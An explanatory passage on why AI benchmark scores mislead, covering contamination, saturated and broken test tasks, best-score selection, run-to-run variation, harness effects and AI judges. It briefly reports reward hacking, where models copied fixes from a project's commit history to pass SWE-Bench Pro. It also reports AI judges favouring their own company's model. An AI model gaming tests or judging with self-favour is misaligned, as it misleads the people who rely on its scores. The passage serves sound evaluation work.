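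Some of the small model's gain came from learning science, since before the extra training it had scored only 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the new ones. The researchers attribute 16 points of its advantage on the public questions to memorisation. The return to the expected order on the new questions is weak evidence, because with only 100 questions a 7-point gap is 1.2 standard errors.

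Contamination also affects leading models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could recall tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software-repair tasks mentioned in the previous section. The tasks come from public projects whose real fixes are online. All three models reproduced details of some fixes from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced both the problem description and the fix when given only a task's identification number.

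OpenAI first noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting with a particular name that the instructions didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's later release notes.

Contamination changes a ranking only if some models benefit more than others. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) examined how much this matters by comparing the accuracy of each of 47 public models on the original questions from four benchmarks with its accuracy on reworded versions. After allowing for any change in difficulty, a model that understands the subject should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorised the originals should do worse on the reworded versions.

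The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When Xiao and Cheng used newly written questions instead of reworded ones, the correlation was 0.972. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed clear signs that the model had benefited more than its peers. The method could detect cheating, since a model that researchers had deliberately trained on the answers to GSM8K fell 17 places on the reworded questions.

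These results support Hardt's defence of rankings, but probably not for today's frontier models. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier and range from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Xiao and Cheng also warn that their method can miss contamination in newer reasoning models and in models whose developers trained them on rewordings of the test. The method can't detect contamination that all the models share, so the scores themselves could still be far too high.

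The usual remedy is to keep writing new questions. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, for example, regularly add recent questions and programming problems. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) applies the idea to predicting newly collected text, but cautions that a recent publication date doesn't prove that a test is clean. A new question can closely resemble one that has been online for years.

### Ceilings and broken questions

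A benchmark also stops being useful when the best systems get nearly everything right. This *saturation* can happen quickly. In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of about 50 mathematics problems meant to be hard even for specialists. The best system solved about 5%. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

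The 97.6% is still good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems like these. But the benchmark can no longer show whether the next system is better, because the score can hardly go any higher. With so few problems, one more right answer is worth about two points. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model was barely ahead of the median one. Testers generally respond to saturation by writing harder questions, which requires rarer experts and more of their time.

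When scores are near a benchmark's maximum, many of the remaining failures may come from flaws in the benchmark itself. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's February 2026 analysis. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 tasks that one of its older models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the instructions never gave, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

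The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult tasks, which makes 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A system that solved every fair task and failed every faulty one would score about 84%, so the leading systems were already close to the limit. A score well above 84% would be a reason to suspect that the system had seen the answers.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of these to be broken, while a panel of engineers judged 249 to be broken. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so there may be more broken tasks.

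Some faults made tasks too easy because the tests accepted incomplete repairs. But by the agents' count, about 23% of tasks had overly strict tests or vague or misleading instructions. A system that failed all of these and passed the rest would score 77%. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so systems must have been passing some tasks that they should not have been able to pass from the instructions alone.

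OpenAI had a stake in discrediting SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 points on it, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. An independent audit partly supports OpenAI's finding. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate of roughly 30%, but it excludes tasks that are too easy.

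Marking is just as error-prone in tests of *tool calling*, in which a system must use outside software, such as a booking database, to do what a customer asks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks: A Validity Audit of Tool-Calling Evaluation*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review complete records of 496 attempts from four such benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5%. The disagreement rate ranged from about 10% on one benchmark to about 31% on another. Scores on the latter also varied widely across 23 runs of the same set-up.

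In one case, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The system correctly answered $708, but the benchmark marked it wrong because the answer key wrongly included the cancelled flights. In another case, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the system transferred the customer to a human without returning anything. The benchmark marked this as a pass because the database hadn't changed and the marking rules didn't require a return.

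Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the overall score. The benchmark that produced both of these examples wrongly failed eight attempts out of 112 and wrongly passed three, so its score was about 4.5 points too low. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched systems if the errors lower one system's score more than the other's. The errors are an even bigger problem for anyone who wants to know which tasks a system can handle, because they need each verdict to be right.

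Testers can catch many of these faults by having people check a sample of the verdicts, including passes as well as failures. Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend scoring separately whether the system used the right tool, finished the task and produced the right outcome. They also offer their own benchmark, whose verdicts matched the experts' in 95.5% of cases. The comparison with the other four benchmarks is only suggestive, because they are promoting a rival product and tested it on different tasks.

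### Picking the best attempt and exploiting the scoring

Developers can also get a misleading result from a well-made benchmark by submitting many versions of a system and publishing only the best score. Suppose a company has 27 equally good versions of the pharmacist's assistant, each of which would get 80% in the long run, and gives each one a different 500-question test. Each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the highest of the 27 scores is on average about two standard errors above the true value. The company could then truthfully announce a score of nearly 84%.

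Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. They argued that a few large companies benefited from private testing and also received much more of the site's data, which those companies could use to tune their models to visitors' tastes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

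The site's operators replied that they had publicly announced the private testing policy and that any developer could use it. They disputed some of the paper's figures. They said that picking the best version raises a score only slightly, because visitors keep voting after the release and the new votes correct a score that was high by luck.

That is a good answer to the problem of luck, and a company can fairly release the best of its 27 versions. But it doesn't help when the company releases a different version from the one tested. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which reached second place, and the public version later ranked about 30 places lower. Singh, Nan and colleagues wanted the site to limit the number of private versions and to stop developers from withdrawing scores. For an ordinary benchmark, testers could run the chosen version again on new questions,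 and outsiders should believe only the score from that second run.

*Leaderboard Incentives* explains this behavior mathematically by modeling developers as players in a game, each deciding how much to tune its model for the benchmark. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Under current practice the game has no such equilibrium, so some developer can always gain by changing its strategy. If the testers instead give every model the same tuning before the test, the game has exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and in it the benchmark ranks the models by their underlying quality.

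AI systems sometimes score well by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test, DeepSWE, in its coding index because some models had copied the solution from the project's commit history, a log of past changes to the code. Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The ranking of these two leading systems therefore depended on whether the index included a test with a known loophole.

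Testers can close this loophole by deleting the history from the system's copy of the project. To find loopholes they haven't thought of, they have to read records of what the system did. They then have to correct the score for any shortcuts, as the evaluator METR does. Outsiders who see only the final percentage can't tell a copied repair from an original one.

### Who keeps the questions

Keeping the questions private protects a benchmark from most contamination. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language test, has a public leaderboard but a private test set, and its creators release only sample questions that don't count towards the score. They acknowledge that this makes results harder to reproduce. Outsiders also can't check the private questions for mistakes. Auditors could find the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because those tasks were public. If the whole set had been private, users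 would have had to rely on its operator to find and report them.

Test questions are also hard to keep private when the system is closed, because the tester has to send them to the developer's computers and trust the developer not to keep them for training. The tester can withhold the answer key, but the developer could work out the answers from the questions.

FrontierMath shows how much can depend on trust in a benchmark's operator. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 with original, unpublished problems. The next month, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some mathematicians who had written problems said nobody had told them about OpenAI's role.

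Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around when o3 was announced, and admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to tell the contributors. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping back a set of problems OpenAI hadn't seen. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the benchmark, but outsiders cannot check a verbal promise between two organisations, one of which was paying the other.

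The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI may have used a better harness and more computing power, the two tests used different problem sets, and the released model was not the one from December. Outsiders could not tell how much each of these contributed to the difference.

A reserve of unseen problems helps if the operator runs the tests itself and publishes separate scores for the seen and unseen problems. If a system does much better on the problems its developer has seen, that exposure probably raised its score, unless those problems are easier. With 50 unseen problems, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for a system that solves half of them, so the comparison would detect only a large advantage. The operator can also publish problems after replacing them, so that outsiders can check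 the quality of past tests without compromising the current one.

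## Repeating a test on the same system

OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI later got about 10%. The harness, computing power, problems and model may all have differed between the two tests. To interpret a gap like that, a tester first needs to know how much the score varies when the test is repeated with no deliberate changes.

*Repeatability* is the agreement between results when the same tester repeats a test on the same system. *Reproducibility* is the agreement between results when a different tester measures the same thing with its own setup. Reproducibility is usually worse because differences between setups add to the run-to-run variation in each tester's results.

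### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software around it normally picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. The same question often gets different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the token with the highest score and the answer should therefore be the same every time.

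Rounding is one reason the same system can give different answers to the same question. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100.4 down to 100, so if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it still has 100. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A model's scores come from billions of additions, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

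Rounding would not make answers differ between runs if the additions always happened in the same order. But companies process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect how the chips split up the sums. The pharmacist's answer may therefore depend on how many other people are using the assistant at that moment.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They asked a large open-weight model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 responses were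 identical, though the model ran more slowly. A developer who accepts the slower speed can therefore make a model much more repeatable, but a customer using a paid interface can't make this change.

Both birthplaces are correct, so that difference was harmless. Small differences matter more for agents, because one changed word can lead to a different command, which returns different information and changes what the agent does next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by the same model to repair the same program at temperature 0. The attempts were identical for 93 tokens. Then one agent searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The first put its repair in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

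Setting the temperature to 0 can also change what the tester is measuring. In one harness, a coding model called DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Its score varied as much between runs at either setting, so the lower temperature didn't make the results more repeatable. Another model, Devstral 2, did about equally well at its recommended temperature and at 0. Testers should probably use the temperature that customers will use, and run the test several times.

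### How much scores vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Researchers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points after running each system once, and many of those improvements could be due to chance.

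The variation was much larger on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks in which an agent has to choose and use outside software tools. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same setup 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that variation came from the language model that judges the attempts. For each task, it writes a new list of what a good attempt should include before deciding whether the agent passed, so two identical attempts could face different criteria. To find out how much of the variation came from the judge, testers would have to save one set of attempts and have the judge mark it repeatedly.

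In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player has to work out. They ran one finished harness, built and used by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ten times on the same 20 games. Its scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4 out of 100 and averaged 48.5. The run in their main results had scored 53.6, about 5 points above that average. An earlier version of the harness had scored only 20.4, well below all ten runs, so the improvement was almost certainly real, though smaller than the main results showed. They chose this harness after seeing the main results, so other harnesses' scores may vary more or less.

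Two smaller studies also recorded how often results on individual tasks changed. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) ran ten models five times each on 28 tasks, in which the models write instructions for particle-physics software. An ordinary program marks the instructions, so none of the variation comes from an AI judge. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) ran one coding agent five times through 32 sessions with a simulated user. Its overall index combines automatic checks with an AI judge's ratings.

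| Test | Runs | Standard deviation of the overall score, in points out of 100 | Changes within single tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview in one harness (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 10 | 1.5 | About 37% of tasks had mixed results over five attempts |
| LiveMCPBench (Vaghasiya and colleagues) | 23 | 5.4 | Not reported |
| ARC-AGI-3, one harness (Lehmann and Vahdati) | 10 | 4.0 | Typical standard deviation of 18.8 points within a game |
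| HEPToolBench (Singh and Vempati) | 5 for each model | 1.3 on average | 17.5% of outcomes changed at least once and 82.5% never did |
| AgentLens (Podivilov and colleagues) | 5 | 0.9 | 16 of 32 sessions sometimes passed the automatic checks and sometimes failed |

### Steady averages, changeable answers

In the last row, half of the sessions changed between passing and failing, but the overall index hardly moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. In any one run, the agent is lucky on some tasks and unlucky on others.

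If the agent has a probability pᵢ of solving task i, and luck on one task has no effect on another, the share of N tasks that it solves varies between runs with

standard deviation = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

Tasks that the agent solves half the time add the most to the sum, while tasks it always solves or always fails add nothing. If each task stays as unpredictable as before, the sum grows in proportion to N but its square root grows only as √N, so dividing by N gives a steadier average on a longer test. The same reasoning applies to scores within games. Dividing the typical ARC-AGI-3 game's 18.8 points by √20 gives 4.2 points for the whole set of 20, close to the 4.0 that Lehmann and Vahdati found.

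On LiveMCPBench, the formula gives a standard deviation of 4.7 points if the agent has the same 69.4% chance of passing every task. The figure would be lower if some tasks were easier than others and the average stayed the same. The actual standard deviation across 23 runs was 5.4 points. Something may have raised or lowered the scores of whole runs, such as a judge that was stricter on some days, but with so few runs the difference could also be due to chance.

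A steady average can reveal little about a system's performance on a single task. In the harness in the table, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. The 37.4-point difference is the share of tasks it solved on some attempts and failed on others. For those tasks, the result of a single attempt was partly luck.

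A hospital that wants to know how often an assistant is right can rely on the steadier average, but the pharmacist gets only one of the assistant's possible answers. Asking again can reveal that the assistant answers a question inconsistently, but it may also repeat the same mistake, as happened with NIST's table problems.

### How many runs to do

To detect a real difference of d points between two agents, a tester needs roughly

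n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points. A tester would then need nine runs of each agent to detect a 2-point difference, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference.

More runs make the score on these tasks more precise, but they don't add new tasks. For DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% on 500 tasks, the usual standard error is 2.1 points. About half of the variance comes from differences between runs, and the rest from which tasks are on the test. Averaging ten runs nearly eliminates the variance between runs but doesn't reduce the rest, so the standard error falls only to about 1.6 points. A tester who wants to know how the agent will do on other people's software would do better to spend some of the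 money for extra runs on new tasks.

A company that runs a test several times can also publish only its best score, just as it can when it tests many versions. Outsiders should look for the average score, the number of runs and the spread. If only one score is given, they should assume it could be from anywhere in the usual range of scores.

### Training the model again

All these studies tested finished models. Researchers rarely repeat the training, because it is expensive. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran only the final stage of training three times, on a small model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The main run took about 46 hours on 24 graphics processors.

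The three resulting models averaged between 20.2% and 21.8% on the main benchmarks, and between 26.5% and 28.5% on benchmarks that Raoof and colleagues had not used during development. They also tested one of the models twice. Its two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, but by about 11 points on a finance test with only 50 tasks. The researchers concluded that most of the variation on individual benchmarks came from the testing rather than the training.

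This final stage of training had improved the model by about 5 points on the main benchmarks, well over the 1.6-point spread between the three versions, so luck in training probably doesn't explain the gain. The runs were not exact copies, since one used a different learning rate and another stopped at a different step. All three started from the same partly trained model, and training from scratch might produce larger differences. Nobody outside the frontier companies can find out how much those companies' models would vary between training runs.

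### Whether it is still the same system

If a pharmacist repeats last spring's test and gets a lower score, the drop may be due to chance, or the company may have changed the assistant. Even a large change in score can be misleading. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither had shown that it could tell the difference. The repeated test detected a change in behaviour, but it did not show the loss of ability that the scores suggested.

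OpenAI had given those two versions different dates, so customers could tell them apart. A company can also change a model and keep offering it under the same name. Lehmann and Vahdati confirmed that all their recorded settings were the same in August and September 2026, but they could not rule out changes by the provider that customers can't see. The nine September runs alone varied about as much, so a change between the two months can't explain most of the variation.

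Open-weight models can also behave differently depending on who runs them. In tests by Podivilov and colleagues, GLM-5.1 averaged 67.3 on their own computers and scored 60.6 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to outside hosts. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the standard deviation on their own computers was only 0.9, but they report only one score for OpenRouter. The model passed more of the automatic checks through OpenRouter, 80.6% compared with 72.5%, but got lower ratings from the judge.

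Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model, came last in the same study with 28.1. Podivilov and colleagues attribute the low score to a fault at OpenRouter that garbled the model's instructions to its tools. The judge reported instructions the software couldn't read in 20 of 21 reviews, but almost all the reviews also recorded successful tool use once the format was right. Anyone who saw only the score would probably have concluded that the model was bad at coding.

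Some changes of host matter less. Singh and Vempati found that Llama 3.3 70B passed 14 of 28 tasks on their own workstation and 16 through GitHub's service. In five more runs on the workstation it passed between 13 and 16, so the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. Speed can also affect results when tasks have a time limit. Raoof and colleagues note that an agent might finish a task in ten minutes with a fast model but need an hour for the same number of steps with a slow one. They gave larger models more time to avoid measuring speed as well as ability.

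#### Comparing answers statistically

Testers can check for a changed model by comparing many of its answers with answers from a reference copy. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect answers to the same prompts from both and calculate

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2S(A, B)

S(A, A) is the average similarity between two answers from the reference copy, S(B, B) is the same average for the service, and S(A, B) is the average similarity between an answer from each. If both run the same model with the same settings, answers should be about as similar across the two groups as within them, and D should be close to zero. To see whether D is larger than chance would produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates D after each shuffle.

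With about ten answers to each prompt, the method typically detected a change 77% of the time. The researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. Such a difference is evidence that a service was not running the published model in the standard way, but it doesn't show whether the host had compressed the model, altered its settings or replaced it, or whether the answers were worse. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that the model is unchanged, since a change may be too small for the test to detect.

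Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, but they can save a large set of its answers on the day of the original test and compare later answers with those. This comparison would detect a change since the test, but not a difference between the tested model and the one the company had described.

#### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a pattern of answers that helps to identify a model. In *LLMmap* (2024), Pasquini and colleagues distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy after as few as eight questions. Fingerprinting could expose a host that sells one company's model under another's name. It is much less useful for showing that the weights are exactly the same, because a compressed or slightly retrained copy may keep the original's fingerprint. An unfamiliar model may also be wrongly matched to a known one.

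A host could cheat on either kind of check if it recognised the test questions and sent only those to the genuine model. Testers can make this harder by mixing their questions with ordinary traffic.

#### Signed records and proofs

Cryptographic methods can provide stronger evidence, but only with the company's cooperation. They often use a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one digit of the file changes the hash. An auditor could record the hash of the weights it tested. Some processors can produce a signed statement, called an *attestation*, giving the hashes of the software and weights they have loaded. If the hash of the weights matches the auditor's, the pharmacist has good evidence that the assistant is running the weights the auditor tested. The pharmacist still has to trust the processor's maker and the processor's security. The attestation also covers only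 what the processor recorded, so the company could still have changed a drug database or a safety filter on another computer.

A company can also supply a mathematical proof that a particular answer came from particular weights, without revealing the weights. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is far too slow for everyday use, but an auditor might ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen answers.

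These methods help the pharmacist decide whether an old test result still applies to the assistant in use today, but none of them shows that an answer is correct.

### When different testers run the same test

Raoof and colleagues tried to reproduce another team's reported score of 62.4% for the coding model OpenSWE-32B on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They downloaded the published weights, copied the main settings and used a harness configuration that the other team had sent them privately. On a subset of 100 tasks, they got 44.0%.

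The subset is unlikely to explain much of the 18-point gap, because the standard error with 100 tasks is about 5 points. Their own 32-billion-parameter model also scored about the same on the subset (55.7%) as on all 500 tasks (54.0%). The most likely cause is an unpublished detail of the original test, but neither team had found it. Having the weights is not enough to ensure that an outsider can reproduce a score, since this attempt failed even with the settings and the original team's help.

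Chemists study this kind of disagreement with interlaboratory comparisons. An organiser sends samples of the same material to many laboratories, and each measures it several times without seeing the others' results. The organiser can then split the total variance into two parts:

reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + between-laboratory variance

If an AI system's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between one tester's runs and 4 points between testers, the total standard deviation would be √(1.5² + 4²), or about 4.3 points. A single tester could not detect the variation between testers, even by repeating the test a hundred times.

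Governments have taken some steps towards comparisons of this kind. In November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of public bodies (since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science), ran its first joint testing exercise. Experts from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led a trial that tested Llama 3.1 405B for general academic knowledge, made-up content in answers that should have relied on a supplied text, and performance in several languages.

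The network reported a second exercise in 2025, led by Singapore. The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about subjects such as privacy and crime. Both people and AI judges marked the answers.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity tests used Cybench and Intercode, two sets of hacking puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string of text. The agents attempted each task ten times.

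Ten attempts are enough to separate tasks that an agent nearly always solves from those it nearly always fails, but they give only a rough estimate of success rates in between. For a task that the agent solves half the time, the standard error of that estimate is 16 percentage points. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, and the testers might wrongly conclude that it can't solve the task.

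The testers also found bugs in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks that agents failed. A missing program or a broken connection can make a task impossible for any agent. Repeating the test on the same faulty computer won't reveal the bug, because the agent will fail every time and the result will look reliable. A second tester with a separately built environment is more likely to notice the bug, as long as the two testers compare results task by task and read the records of the failures.

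The third exercise was only partly an interlaboratory comparison. The participants shared tasks and methods, which made it easier to find faults in the tests. But they also divided up the work, and when one institute tests in French and another in Japanese, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the language or the institute. The network said its main aim was to learn how to test agents, not to compare results. The exercise is good evidence of what goes wrong in such tests, but it doesn't show how far two institutes' scores would generally differ. To measure that, several institutes would have to build their own setups and each run the same tasks on the same version of a model many times.

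### When AI judges disagree with people

A program can mark a hacking puzzle by checking whether the agent found the required string. Deciding whether an agent has leaked sensitive information often takes judgement, so testers often use an AI judge. In the third joint exercise, AI judges disagreed with people on about 23% of cases in one set of results and about 28% in another.

As in the tool-calling benchmarks, wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out in the overall score, so testers need to report them separately. If people would pass 60 of 100 attempts, and the judge passes those 60 and wrongly passes another 24, the score rises from 60% to 84%. A judge can also give the same wrong verdict every time.

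People make mistakes too, especially when they have to read long records of an agent's work. Podivilov and colleagues say that in preliminary, informal trials, an AI judge agreed with people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. They have not yet done a formal study.

One study measured how much the choice of judge matters by having GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 compare the same pairs of coding sessions. In each pair, one agent ran on GPT-5.5 and the other on Sonnet 4.6. The judges picked different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of the comparisons, each judge preferred the agent that ran on its own company's model, and in 5% each preferred the rival's. The bias was strongest in ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so the overall winner did not depend on the judge, but in a closer contest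 it could have. A hospital comparing assistants from two companies would do better to use a third company's model as the judge and have its own pharmacists mark some of the same answers.

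## Comparing systems built for different purposes

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both scores in an announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The 100% run cost $4,100, compared with $24,200 for the other.

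If one model's scores can be 30 points apart, a hospital should be careful about drawing strong conclusions from a gap between two different assistants. Those assistants probably differ in training, harness, budget and safeguards, and any of these differences could have caused the gap.

### Two harnesses for the same games

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, describes the two setups. The *standard harness* gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The *provider adapter* uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the record of the game when that record gets too long (*compaction*).

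OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, after the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in it. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

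In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the same public games. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, then test the program against what happens in the game. If a game scored below 80, they reran it with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. These reruns must have helped, but they seem unlikely to explain most of the 82-point gain.

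A harness can also contain knowledge from its human designers. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize therefore kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard. Its co-founder François Chollet later said that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet concedes that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

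Readers can still easily compare the wrong numbers. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6, released two months later, at 99.95%, in a column that doesn't name the harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives the 99.95% figure. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. If that harness changed little over the summer, about 55 points of the 92-point rise came from the new model, and the other 37 appeared only with the adapter.

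The choice of harness can change which company's model ranks first. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness, while ARC Prize's results page lists 97.7%. The higher score is presumably from the provider adapter, the only other harness that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes for general models.

| | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
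|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Fable leads Astra by about 9 points without the adapter and trails by about 2 with it. The adapter added about 30 points to Astra's score and 19 to Fable's. Statisticians call this 11-point difference an *interaction*, meaning that the adapter's effect depends on the model. Part of the difference comes from the benchmark's ceiling, because Fable could not have gained more than 21 points.

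The harness also affects how much other settings matter. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. A tester who used only the adapter would have concluded that reasoning effort hardly matters in these games.

### Whether the harness matters more than the model

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when leading models are closely matched and the tasks are long, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. One of its examples is Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the software-repair benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The six leading models in SEAL were 4.9 points apart, about half the gap between Opus 4.5's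 two scores.

Those figures come from a public leaderboard, so the two runs may have differed in other ways. To control for this, Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal harness could not retry failed steps or shorten the record. The improved one could do both, and the full one also checked the model's work at every step and could return to an earlier point after a mistake.

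| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
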